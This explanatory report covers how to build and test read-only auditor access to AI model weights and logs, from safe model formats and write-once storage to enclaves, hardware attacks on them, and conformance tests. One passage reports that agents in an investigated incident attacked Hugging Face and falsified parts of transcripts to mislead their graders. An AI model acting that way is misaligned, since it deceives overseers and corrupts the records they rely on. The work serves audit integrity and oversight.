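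Dirty Pipe let an attacker change the copy of a file that the kernel keeps in memory to speed up reading. Other programs that opened the file saw the altered version, but the disk might keep the original, and the alteration could vanish when the kernel discarded its copy. An auditor who hashed a file during such an attack and again after a restart could get two different hashes even though the disk had never changed. Mathematically verified kernels offer much stronger assurance against such flaws, but AI companies run their training clusters on Linux.

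### Model files that run code

Opening a model file can run a program. Developers who use Python, the main language of machine learning, have often saved models in a format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Those instructions can call other functions, so whoever prepared the file can make the computer run commands when someone loads it. The commands run with the permissions of the person or service that loads the file.

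In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. One of them gave an outsider control of any computer that loaded it. In an audit, a company's checkpoint could carry code that alters the auditor's tools or results. The auditor could also give back a fine-tuned copy that contains malicious code. If a company service loaded that copy, the code could use the service's permissions to overwrite the original checkpoint, which would make the service another confused deputy.

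The usual protection is a file format that can hold only data. Hugging Face's safetensors format, for example, contains the weights and a short description of their names, sizes and number types. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and runs no instructions from the file. The company and auditor now need to trust only the developers of the loading program, whose task is much simpler. However, the file cannot include the custom program objects that some research code saves along with the weights, so the auditor may need to rebuild parts of an experiment by hand.

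A restricted loader for the old pickle format is a weaker protection. PyTorch, a software library that many AI researchers use, has a setting that is meant to load weights from pickle files and reject anything that could run code. In April 2025 its maintainers disclosed that a crafted file could run code despite the setting, so people who had followed the earlier safety advice had been exposed. They told users to upgrade to version 2.6. Even a perfect data format leaves a gap, because weights need software to run them. If that software arrives in the same package, somebody has to read it before running it.

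### Write-once storage

Write-once storage accepts new data but prevents existing data from being changed or deleted until a set date. Companies once used optical discs for this. Cloud providers now do it in software, such as Amazon's Object Lock. In its stricter mode, no account, including the customer's main administrator account, can shorten the lock or delete a protected file early. A looser mode lets administrators with a special permission override the lock, so a company that promises write-once storage needs to say which mode it uses.

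If an AI company puts its agent transcripts in locked storage as the agents produce them, neither auditors nor the company's own managers can edit them later. This is the only design here that also restrains the company, which makes it valuable to the public. Everyone still has to trust the storage provider, whose staff control the software and the clock that decides when a lock ends. The lock doesn't affect reading, so it doesn't prevent any audit work. But it may conflict with a legal duty to delete personal data that turns up in the transcripts.

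Object Lock protects a particular version of a file, but an account with write permission can still store a newer version under the same name. A program that requests the file without specifying a version will then receive the new one, even though the original is intact. The auditor's account therefore needs to be blocked from adding data too, which also keeps fake entries out of the logs. Programs that use the checkpoints need to request exact versions.

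Write-once storage protects only the records stored in it. In December 2016 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for failing to keep electronic records in the write-once form the rules required. Some of the firms had left hundreds of millions of records in storage that allowed changes. The firms had failed to use write-once storage for all the records they were supposed to, sometimes for years, but the technology itself had not failed.

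### Handing over a copy

An auditor who works on a separate copy, on a machine with no connection to the company's systems, cannot change the original. This holds even if the auditor's account, software or intentions can't be trusted, but only if the two copies are truly separate, as the previous section explained.

Companies rarely agree to give auditors a copy of their best models. An auditor's copy can leak, as copies of Meta's LLaMA did. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no external evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret. They add that evaluators sometimes get direct access to weights for high-stakes work such as studying activations, but that these evaluators tend to have deep relationships with the company. A copy also goes out of date, so an auditor who wants to watch a model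 during training needs a new one for every checkpoint. Nor can an auditor test the company's live monitoring on a copy of the weights.

Copying logs is easier, but the auditor then depends on whoever selects them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, faced this problem when they investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. Their three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises, working from extracts that held more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 agent transcripts. The researchers pointed out gaps in their second report to OpenAI, which invited them back to examine a fuller set of transcripts that still lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity.

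Some of the records were also false before anyone copied them. The agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, to mislead the software they expected to grade them. A perfect copy would have reproduced every falsified line, and its hash would have matched the original's. Preventing auditors from changing logs is of little use to the public if the AI systems under investigation can write to them.

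### One-way network links

A data diode is a network link whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. In a common design, the sending side has a light source and the receiving side has only a light sensor, so the optical fibre between them cannot carry anything back. An AI company could put its log store on the sending side and the auditor's computers on the receiving side. The auditor could then read each entry soon after it appeared, but would have no electronic route to the store.

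Operators of power stations and military networks use such links because their security does not depend on a policy or a kernel. Someone still has to install the hardware the right way round and make sure no second cable bypasses it. The auditor also has to trust the company's export program, which controls what is sent.

The link rules out any work that needs a reply. The receiving auditor cannot use it to prompt the company's running model, request another transcript or report a damaged file. Senders usually transmit extra data so that the receiver can repair errors, but a file that fails to arrive stays missing until someone notices and calls the sender. If the company sends the weights across, the auditor can run experiments on them locally, but the company then faces the same risk of theft as with any other copy.

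Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, spread on USB drives to the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection, and damaged centrifuges there. Natanz used an isolated network rather than a data diode, but a USB drive bypasses either. The same could happen during an audit without any malice. An engineer who likes one of the auditor's analysis scripts and carries it back to the company's cluster has moved data against the direction of the link.

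### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor that runs code in isolation and can report which code it is running. Each chip derives a signing key from secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into it. When an enclave starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hashes, producing a report called an attestation. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory so that the computer's owner cannot read it, using a temporary key that it destroys when the enclave stops.

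An attestation is useful only if its readers know what software the hashes stand for. In the scheme Trask and colleagues describe, each layer of software hashes the next before starting it, so the report covers everything from the enclave's firmware to the application. The developers publish source code that always builds to exactly the same file, so anyone can build it, compute the hashes and compare them with the report. Each party also includes a fresh random number in its request, which prevents someone from passing off an old report as a new one.

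An enclave does not block writing by itself, because it can run programs that overwrite files as well as programs that read them. Trask and colleagues point out that if the enclave's software allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the code after the report had gone out. The way the parties use the enclave protects the weights. The company sends a copy of the weights into it, both sides approve the code before it runs, and the enclave shuts down at the end. The original checkpoint never leaves the company's storage, and nothing in the enclave needs permission to write there.

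OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested this with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. The partners used harmless stand-ins for their secrets. GPT-2, an old and openly available model, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset replaced the institute's test questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU (the type of chip that runs AI models) to support this kind of protection.

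A researcher wrote the evaluation code using invented data with the same structure as the real data. Staff on both sides reviewed the code, checked the attestation and signed their approval, and a shared log recorded each action. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the code and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that. The pilot tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation, and nobody tried to break in. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial did not reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

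*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August that Google DeepMind had let outside evaluators test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. The auditing institute AVERI used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. Both sides could hide parts of their code if the hidden parts called only functions from an agreed list that cannot send data out of the enclave. A similar list could leave out every function that writes to permanent storage, which would let a company approve an auditor's code without reading all of it.

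The people who rely on an enclave have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider not to collude against them. They also have to trust some of the manufacturer's lowest-level software without checking it, because its source code is secret. The only special power the party that launches the enclave gets is to turn it off.

The audit work becomes more rigid. In the Gemini pilots, the evaluators received summary scores, and code ran only after both sides had approved it. That suits a fixed benchmark, but an auditor looking for hidden behaviour usually follows one odd result to the next and would need a new approval at every step. Auditors can still look inside the model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes tests by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. Pour Demain's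 researchers ran a tool for recording activations inside an enclave spanning eight GPUs. Enclave protection made this work about a third slower, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for ordinary use of a model. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service used in the tests, but they explain what causes the slowdown. The tool forces the processor to send the GPU its instructions one at a time, and the enclave has to encrypt that traffic.

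#### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat enclaves by tapping the connection between a processor and its memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that two of them, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only on computers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The third, TEE.fail, worked on DDR5, the newer memory that the latest enclaves use.

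The *TEE.fail* attack (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) requires a small device between a memory module and its slot, and control of the computer's operating system. Chuang and colleagues built the device from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack exploits a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. To protect far more memory than earlier chips could, manufacturers chose a method that always encrypts the same data to the same text. They also dropped the checks that would have detected altered or outdated memory contents. Chuang and colleagues recovered the secret key that an Intel machine uses to sign its attestations by watching for repeated patterns in the encrypted text.

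With that key, they could sign a report for any software, on a machine that Intel's system listed as fully up to date. They also ran GPU workloads with no protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation check. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with a software update. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, because its enclaves were never meant to withstand physical attacks.

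These attacks require physical access to the server, so the risk depends on who hosts it. An auditor who logs in to an enclave at a cloud provider cannot open the server and insert a device, so the attacks give that auditor no way to write. If the company hosts the enclave, it could use them against the auditor by signing an attestation for the approved code, running something else and sending back whatever results it wanted. If the auditor hosts the enclave, the company's weights are at risk instead. It therefore makes sense to use a cloud provider that neither side controls, and to check that the machine is in that provider's building. Chuang and colleagues report that several operators have begun to add such location checks.

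Ordinary software faults are a problem too. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits of an enclave system that Meta built to run AI features for WhatsApp. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the issues the firm had found and partly fixed another four. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why. The audit appears to have worked well, but its findings also suggest that an enclave no outsider has examined probably contains undiscovered faults.

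### Memory disturbance

Reading one piece of data can change another piece stored beside it. A computer's main memory holds each bit as a tiny electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Every time the computer opens a row to read it, the neighbouring rows lose a little charge. The memory prevents errors by refreshing every row many times a second, but if a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. This effect is called Rowhammer. Access control does not prevent it, because the program is allowed to read its own data and never tries to access the data that changes.

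Researchers had studied Rowhammer on ordinary processors for a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar demonstrated it on a separate GPU in *GPUHammer* (2025). They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. They tested four sections of its memory for about 30 hours each and found eight bits that would flip. To flip the most sensitive one, they had to open a single row about 12,300 times within one refresh period of 23 milliseconds. No auditor would do that by accident while running a model, particularly since the memory has built-in defences that an attacker must evade.

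Eight bits sounds like very little, but one is enough to ruin a model. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. The exponent sets the scale, and its top bit is worth 16. If that bit flips from 0 to 1, the weight is normally multiplied by

2¹⁶ = 65,536,

so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. One number of that size can swamp everything the model calculates afterwards.

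Lin and colleagues tried this on five well-known image-recognition models. One such flip cut the models' average accuracy from 71 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The best model, ResNet50, fell from 80 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. Flips in the fraction bits had almost no effect. These are worst cases, because the attackers made up to 50 attempts per model, each aimed at a different weight, and reported the most damaging, though on average the models had lost over 99 per cent of their accuracy after eight attempts.

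The experiment had two important conditions: the attacker and the victim shared a GPU, and error correction was off. Error correction stores extra bits that let the memory detect and repair small errors, but on these cards it takes up about 6.5 per cent of the memory and slows AI work by 3 to 10 per cent, so some cloud providers leave it off. The same tests produced no bit flips on an RTX 3080 laptop card or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory, HBM.

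Attacks published in 2026 went much further than damaging a weight. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which record what part of memory each program may use. Corrupting an entry there let an ordinary program read and write all of the GPU's memory, and then take control of the whole computer. The change in *GPUHammer* affected a copy in memory and would disappear when someone reloaded the model, but a program that controls the computer can use any right the computer has, including any right to overwrite stored checkpoints. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes two similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, which worked only with a protection called the IOMMU switched off. GPUBreach worked with it on.

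NVIDIA's main advice was to switch error correction on. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that this is not enough on the cards they tested. With error correction off, their improved method caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four GPU models, compared with 16 per gigabyte for GPUHammer. The cards' error correction can repair one wrong bit in each 16 bytes and detect two, but three can cause it to make a false repair. With error correction on, an A6000 had 94 errors that it detected but could not repair, and one that it did not detect. The researchers used errors of both kinds to take control of the computer. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

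The risk to an audit depends on the hardware. Lin and colleagues saw no flips on the HBM GPUs they tested or on newer cards with GDDR6. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, such as the A100 and H100, use HBM, so an auditor of a large model is unlikely to be using a card with a demonstrated weakness. These results don't rule out flips on those cards, because GPUHammer found only eight on the A6000, and a year later a better method found more than 100,000 per gigabyte on the same model of card.

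The precautions are fairly cheap. A company can give auditors a GPU that no other job shares, which protects other people's models from corruption. Because GPUBreach can take over even a computer with only one user, the auditors' computer should also have no permission to write to the original weights or logs. An auditor who can send prompts to a model but cannot run their own code has no practical way to carry out any of these attacks.

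### The designs compared

The designs work well together because they tend to fail for different reasons. For example, an auditor could work on a copy of a checkpoint, in a data-only format, on a machine whose account has no rights over the original. An error in the account policy would then expose only the copy. The table lists the risks that remain when a company uses each design alone. Memory disturbance is also a risk wherever an auditor can run code on vulnerable hardware.

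| Design | Who must be trusted | Remaining write paths |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud account policy | Administrators, and developers of the software that tells reads from writes | Read permissions that allow more than reading; keys in readable files; confused deputies |
| Read-only file system | Kernel developers, and anyone who can remount the disk | Journal replay; kernel flaws; other computers with write access to the same storage |
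| Data-only model format | Developers of the loading program | Flaws in the loader; code supplied alongside the weights |
| Write-once storage | The storage provider | New versions under an old name; invented log entries; records kept elsewhere |
| Separate copy | Whoever selects and makes the copy | Scripts or models that return to the company; storage shared with the original |
| One-way network link | Installers, and staff on both sides | USB drives, email or a second connection |
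| Trusted execution environment | The chip manufacturer, the host and the people who approve the code | Approved code that can reach the original; flaws in the enclave's software; false attestations by someone with physical access |

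## How conformance tests of read-only access are built

A company that has blocked an auditor's writes must still check that the blocks work on its own systems. Conformance tests compare what a system does with what its specification requires. For read-only access, most are negative tests, in which a tester with the auditor's permissions attempts a forbidden change. The system passes only if the attempt has no effect.

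Shen (2023) points out in *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* that users seldom report excess permissions, because a system that allows too much appears to work normally. Someone therefore has to look for them. The US bank Capital One, for example, discovered a breach affecting more than 100 million people four months after the configuration error that caused it.

### From the policy to a list of write actions

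A tester would first split the claim that auditors have read-only access to model data, which is too vague to test, into requirements that a system either meets or fails. For auditor-1, these could be that nothing the account does changes a checkpoint or adds, alters or removes an entry in the logs under audit, that it cannot change the access policy, and that it can open every file the audit covers. *The Formal Metabasis For Conformity Assessment of Information Security Software and Hardware* (Barabanov, Grishin and Markov, 2013) describes how to test security products against Russian government requirements. Each requirement has its own test, with a written purpose, steps, the results to record and the result that counts as a pass. Agreeing on the passing result in advance makes it harder to explain away an awkward result later.

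The policy itself may be wrong. If it accidentally gives auditors write access to an old log folder, tests derived from it will pass when those writes succeed. Software can enforce a faulty policy perfectly, so a 2017 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), SP 800-192 by Vincent Hu, Rick Kuhn and Dylan Yaga, treats checking that a policy expresses what was intended as a separate task. In an audit, the expected results should therefore come from the company's promise, not from its configuration files.

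The tester next lists the actions that could change data. Their names don't reliably identify them, since someone can also destroy a file by setting it to expire tomorrow. The tester also lists the entry points where an auditor can make a request, because different software may check permissions at each one. The table gives an example.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Write action (12) | Create, overwrite, append, shorten, delete, rename, copy another file over it, restore an old version, point its name at another file, change permissions, change labels, change expiry date |
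| Entry point (5) | Mounted disk, storage service's programming interface, web console, job scheduler, AI assistant |
| Class of data (4) | Released weights, checkpoints, logs, access policy |
| Session state (3) | New login, connection that opened as a read, login that the company has revoked |

The access policy counts as data here because editing it opens a write path. The session states are there to catch flaws like the one in Kubernetes.

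### Running a test and judging its effect

Suppose a test checks whether auditor-1 can overwrite a checkpoint by submitting a job to the scheduler from a new login. The tester puts a stand-in checkpoint in the store, records its hash, and lists the store's file names, versions, permissions, labels and expiry dates. An engineer's account then tries the same overwrite on a second stand-in, and this attempt should succeed. If it fails, perhaps because of a typo in the command, a failed attempt by auditor-1 would not show that the access controls work. Next, auditor-1 submits the job and the tester records the reply. After any scheduled programs have run, the tester hashes the first stand-in and lists the store's details again, then compares both with the originals.

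The wait matters. With the weekly report script, a test that ended on Thursday would have passed, because the damage came on Friday night.

The engineer's attempt is a positive test, which checks that a permitted action works. Other positive tests should check that auditor-1 can open each file and gets back the correct contents, because a system that refused every request would pass all the negative tests.

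The reply to a write attempt is weak evidence of whether auditor-1 can write. A program can overwrite a file, fail at a later step and return an error. A web console can refuse a request that the underlying programming interface would accept. A reply can also report success when the write was blocked. Lyle, Mead and Rider (2007) note in *Disk Drive I/O Commands and Write Blocking* that a device protecting a disk may do this because an error message makes some computers freeze.

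An unchanged hash is better evidence than a program's report about the data, because it is computed from the data itself. But it covers only the file's contents, so the tester also needs the list of permissions and expiry dates. It also cannot reveal a change that someone reversed before the second measurement, or a change to a copy in memory.

The tester should also look for the attempt in the access log. Barabanov and colleagues check that the log records every access attempt made during their tests. This check would have exposed the missing records in the Kubernetes case.

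### Choosing from 720 tests

If every combination in the table is possible, the exhaustive suite has

12 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 720 tests.

At five minutes each, the 720 tests would take 60 hours. Adding a sixth entry point would add 144 more, because every entry point has to be tested in combination with all the other factors. Barabanov and colleagues describe the same problem in certification work, where the number of operations needed to test every combination is the number of accounts times the number of objects times the number of rights. As one remedy, they suggest covering only combinations of a few factors at a time.

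A suite that covers every pair of values needs at least 60 tests, because each of the 12 actions must meet each of the 5 entry points and one test can cover only one such pair. Sixty are also enough. Number the values of each factor from zero, in the order of the table. For action *a* through entry point *e*, choose

data class = remainder of (*a* + *e*) ÷ 4,
session state = remainder of (*a* + *e*) ÷ 3.

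Every pair of values from any two factors then appears in some test. Covering every triple needs at least 240 tests, the number of ways to combine an action, an entry point and a class of data. If *c* is the number assigned to the data class, setting the session state to the remainder of (*a* + *e* + *c*) ÷ 3 covers every triple in exactly 240 tests.

| Suite | Tests | Time at five minutes each | Share of all 720 combinations |
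|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 60 | 5 hours | 1 in 12 |
| Every triple | 240 | 20 hours | 1 in 3 |
| Exhaustive | 720 | 60 hours | All |

Suppose the job scheduler wrongly lets auditors append to logs but blocks every other write. The 60-test suite would miss this fault because it appends through the scheduler only once, and the formula makes the target of that test a checkpoint. The 240-test suite would find it. But if the fault appears only after the company has revoked the login, perhaps because the scheduler caches old permissions, the 240-test suite would miss it too. Its only test that appends to a log through the scheduler uses a connection that opened as a read.

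How much this matters depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a real fault. Barabanov and colleagues say empirical data show that most software failures come from combinations of two to six parameters, but they give no figures for access control. With only four factors and an automated test program, there is little reason to skip any of the 720 tests. The reductions become valuable when the lists are longer, and a large cloud provider may offer thousands of distinct actions. The 60-test suite would also make a good quick check after each software update.

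Even the exhaustive suite covers only the values that somebody thought to list. A tester who hadn't thought of connections that open as reads would have missed the Kubernetes flaw, however many combinations they ran. Each test is also a single action, whereas an auditor can take several in a row. Trying every ordered pair of tests would take 720 × 720 = 518,400 runs. It is more practical to write a few longer tests by hand for known routes, such as editing a script and waiting for a service account to run it.

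### Tests with published answers

Some access control software comes with a standard test suite. For example, the standards body OASIS publishes XACML, a language for writing access policies. Each XACML conformance test consists of a policy, a request and the response that the decision engine, the software that reads the policy and decides on the request, should give.

In *An automated model-based test oracle for access control systems*, Bertolino, Daoudagh and colleagues (2018) tested a program they had written to predict the right response to any request. They first used 98 tests from the suite for version 2.0, which check how an engine looks up facts about a user, matches requests to rules, calculates functions and combines rules that disagree. The program's answer agreed with the published one in all 98 cases. They then generated 372 requests for the same policies and ran them on three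 existing engines, and the program's answer always matched the answer most of them gave.

A computer can generate test requests far faster than people can work out the correct responses, so testers need a program to work them out. Tests of read-only access largely avoid this problem, because the correct response to any write request from an auditor is to refuse it.

An engine that passes these tests interprets policies correctly, at least in the cases tried. The tests use their own policies, so they cannot reveal a mistake in the company's. They also check only the engine's decision, not whether other software carries it out or whether a file changed. Bertolino and colleagues left out the attribute-lookup tests in which the engine returns an error, but an AI company should include such cases, because a storage program might treat an error as permission.

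Shen reports that few organisations use XACML today, partly because its policies are hard to maintain and its central decision point is poorly suited to cloud systems. An AI company could still copy the test format, because an auditor can easily inspect and rerun a list of policies, requests and expected results.

### Rule coverage

The simplest measure of a test suite's thoroughness is rule coverage, the percentage of a policy's rules that the system uses when evaluating the test requests. Lonetti and Marchetti (2018), in *On-line tracing of XACML-based policy coverage criteria*, use stricter measures. For each rule, they check whether the suite includes requests inside and outside the rule's scope, and whether some requests meet any extra condition in the rule while others fail it.

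One example is a four-rule policy for a library. A suite of six requests, each naming one user, one action and one resource, reached 100 per cent on three coverage measures but 75 per cent on the fourth. It missed a rule that lets a user called Julius write to the books if he is also a professor or administrator, because no request gave both his name and his role. A suite of 64 requests, which allowed several values at once, reached 100 per cent on all four measures.

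Lonetti and Marchetti repeated the comparison on three policies from Fedora, a program for managing digital archives. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest of the four measures.

| Policy | Rules | Simple requests | Coverage | Combined requests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| demo-5 | 3 | 36 | 33.5–71.5% | 2,048 | 100% |
| demo-11 | 3 | 12 | 14.3–66.7% | 256 | 100% |
| demo-26 | 2 | 3 | 0–66.7% | 32 | 100% |

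These policies have only two or three rules each, yet the simple suites missed much of them. Lonetti and Marchetti suggest starting with the simple suite and adding requests for whatever it has not covered, since thousands of requests can become unmanageable. The missed library rule points to a risk for audits when an account belongs to two groups. An auditor who once worked with the company's engineers might still be in a group that can write to checkpoints, and tests that use a new auditor account would not reveal this.

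A test suite can cover every rule and still be poor at finding faults, because a request can trigger a rule without being one of the requests that the rule wrongly allows.

### Mutation analysis

Mutation analysis measures more directly how well a suite finds faults. The tester makes many copies of the policy, plants one small fault in each and runs the suite on all of them. Each faulty copy is a mutant. If a test gives a different result on the mutant than on the original, the suite has detected the fault, or "killed" the mutant. Ennahbaoui and El Hajji (2013), in *Mutation Analysis for Security*, define the mutation score as

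number of mutants killed ÷ total number of mutants.

Some planted faults don't change the outcome of any request, so no test can detect them. The tester has to remove these faults, called equivalent mutants, before calculating the score.

Consider a policy with four rules, where the system applies the first one that fits:

1. Refuse any attempt by an auditor to write to a checkpoint.
2. Allow auditors to read anything.
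3. Allow engineers to read and write anything.
4. Refuse everything else.

The table shows six faults that someone might plant in it, each with a test that detects it.

| Planted fault | Test that detects it |
|---|---|
| Rule 1 allows instead of refusing | An auditor writes to a checkpoint |
| Rule 2 also allows writing | An auditor writes to a log |
| Rule 4 allows instead of refusing | An auditor writes to a log |
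| Rule 2 refuses instead of allowing | An auditor reads a checkpoint |
| Rule 3 allows only reading | An engineer writes to a checkpoint |
| Rule 1 is missing | An account in both groups writes to a checkpoint |

A suite that only tests whether an auditor can write to a checkpoint detects 1 of the 6 mutants. Adding a test that writes to a log raises the score to 3, and the two positive tests raise it to 5. The mutant with the missing rule is the hardest to detect. It lets an auditor who is also in the engineers' group overwrite the checkpoint under rule 3, but a tester might dismiss it as equivalent because rule 4 still blocks writes by ordinary auditors.

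Software can produce both the mutants and the tests. Shen describes a tool by Evan Martin and Tao Xie that reverses a policy's rules one at a time, then searches for requests that get different answers from the original and the altered version. It keeps a small set of requests that still meets the coverage target. People must check the expected answers, because the tool starts from the existing policy, and any mistake in that policy will appear in the generated tests as a correct answer.

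A high score is evidence only about the kinds of fault the tester planted. The six above are all errors in a policy, whereas many of the write paths in the previous section came from other software. A tester can plant such paths too, for example by leaving an engineer's access key in a readable log or giving the job scheduler's account write permission. Ennahbaoui and El Hajji propose something similar for judging penetration tests, in which people try to break into a system. Their planted faults include missing checks on user input and write access for an application that should only read a database. They warn that this method is hard to automate, because somebody has to devise an attack for each fault.

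### NIST's tests of forensic write blockers

The closest precedent for testing read-only access comes from criminal investigation. Police who examine a seized computer must not alter its disk, but starting the computer can do so. NIST researchers recorded Windows XP sending 967 write commands to a disk while starting up. Investigators therefore use write blockers, which let a computer read a disk but not change it. A hardware write blocker is a small device on the cable between the computer and the disk. NIST tests write blockers in its Computer Forensics Tool Testing project.

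#### The required behaviour

*A Strategy for Testing Hardware Write Block Devices* (2006) explains how the project's requirement changed. It starts from a simple version, that a blocker should block all write commands. This was ambiguous, since the SECURITY ERASE UNIT command can wipe a disk without having "write" in its name. The testers therefore defined a wider category of modifying operations, which includes any operation that changes data, could change data or is a necessary step towards changing it, as well as any operation that the disk's specification does not define.

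The final requirement is that the blocker must never send a modifying operation to the protected disk, whatever the computer sends it. This wording also covers blockers that translate commands between formats and might create a harmful command themselves. Three more requirements cover reading. The blocker must return the data the computer asks for, report facts such as the disk's size accurately and pass on any errors from the disk.

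#### The test procedure

NIST's draft *Hardware Write Blocker (HWB) Assertions and Test Plan* (2005) sets out nine test cases. The method depends on whether the tester has a command generator, which can send commands that ordinary software rarely uses, and a protocol analyser, which records every command that passes along a cable.

| Equipment | What the tester does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
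| Neither | Tries to change the disk with ordinary software, then compares hashes | Nobody knows which commands the software sent |
| Analyser only | Does the same while recording the commands | Covers only commands that the software happens to use |
| Generator only | Sends known write commands, then examines the disk | Detects only commands that leave a visible change |
| Both | Sends every feasible command and records what reaches the disk | Needs the most equipment |

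In the simplest case, the tester creates three folders on a disk, puts two files in one of them and hashes the whole disk. The tester then starts the computer with the blocker attached and tries to create a file, delete a file, delete a folder, create a folder and copy a file. After shutting down the computer, the tester hashes the disk again, and the blocker passes if the two hashes match. The plan requires both a small and a large disk because disks above about 138 gigabytes need different commands.

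A test disk's hash can stay the same even when the write blocker has failed. Suppose a blocker stops every write command in the fifth version of a disk standard but lets through those added in the sixth and seventh. A test disk that follows only the fourth version will ignore the newer commands, so its hash won't change. An analyser would show that the commands had got through, and a newer disk would carry them out.

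#### Products that passed and failed

One early failure was HDL, a program written by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. NCJRS (2004), the US justice department's reference service, summarises the report on version 0.4. The program blocked every command its documentation said it would block, but it let through five others that could change a disk's contents or accessibility, including one called Extended Write.

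Lyle and colleagues explain that the program was older than the extended commands, which manufacturers had introduced for disks larger than 8 gigabytes. Versions 0.4 and 0.5 blocked known write commands and allowed everything else. From version 0.7, the police allowed only commands known to be safe, because nobody was sure what some of the obscure ones did. Version 0.8 always blocked commands that would have changed a protected disk, according to the OJP summary of its test report. An account policy that refuses anything no rule allows will likewise block a new kind of write when a storage provider adds one.

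Hardware devices had problems too. One let through several commands that could modify a disk, including one that replaces the disk's internal software, though Lyle and colleagues note that people rarely send these commands without special tools. NIJ's *Test Results for Hardware Write Block Devices* (2006) reports that another device, MyKey NoWrite, blocked every command that would have changed user or operating system data. It also refused some read commands, which shows that strict blocking can interfere with reading.

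*An Alternate Methodology for Validating Hardware Write Block Devices* (Livelsberger, 2012) shows that the usual test can easily miss a fault. Investigators typically tried to write to and format a protected disk, then checked whether it had changed. The two main families of disk commands had 17 and 20 write commands, but an operating system uses only a few of them, so this test left the rest untried. Livelsberger used a program that sent many of these commands, each to a different place on the disk, so the location of any change would identify the command that caused it.

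He tested three blockers from leading manufacturers. One allowed the WRITE 16 command to change the disk over a USB connection. Every operating system he had tested used WRITE 10, so the usual test would have missed the fault. The blocker also reported the disk as read-only, which gave some protection because modern operating systems respect that label. Its firmware dated from 2008, and the manufacturer has since fixed the fault.

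An AI company can borrow much of this method. It can send requests directly to each programming interface rather than through ordinary tools, give every test its own stand-in file, and record both what reaches the storage and whether the data changed. The main difference is that a write blocker controls the only cable to a disk and the disk standard has only 256 possible command codes, whereas a training cluster has many routes to the same data and no comparable limit on what programs can request. The two cases would be much more alike if the company sent all auditor requests through a single gateway that accepted only a short list of read commands.

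### Testing on a replica

A negative test attempts a forbidden write, so if the write succeeds, the test has already changed something. Testing whether auditor-1 can delete checkpoints, for example, could delete a real one. Testers therefore run destructive tests on a replica, a separate system with the same software and policy but stand-in data. The results apply to the live system only if the replica matches it in every way that affects writing.

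As NIST's example of the older disk shows, a test can miss a fault when the replica differs from the live system. A replica running an older version of the storage software may reject a new kind of request that the live system would carry out. Small stand-in files can also hide faults, because cloud storage services take very large files in parts, using different requests from those for small files. A test with a one-megabyte checkpoint may therefore never try the requests that write a real one.

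Live systems also collect changes that the official configuration files don't record. An engineer may have given a group temporary write access during an emergency and forgotten to remove it. The weekly report script and the service account that runs it may exist only on the live system. A replica built from those files would lack these changes, so every test on it could pass even if auditors can write to the live system.

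The company can reduce this risk by exporting the policies, group memberships, software versions and scheduled jobs from both systems and accounting for every difference. This only involves reading, so it is safe to repeat on the live system before and during the audit. The auditor should see the comparison, since the company could otherwise present a replica that is better protected than the live system.

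Some systems can also report whether an account may take an action without carrying it out. Kubernetes has a command for this, and Amazon's cloud has a policy simulator. Both can test the live policy safely, but they predict only whether an action would be allowed, not what it would do. In the Kubernetes case, such a check would have correctly reported that the account had only "get" permission, and would have missed the flaw.

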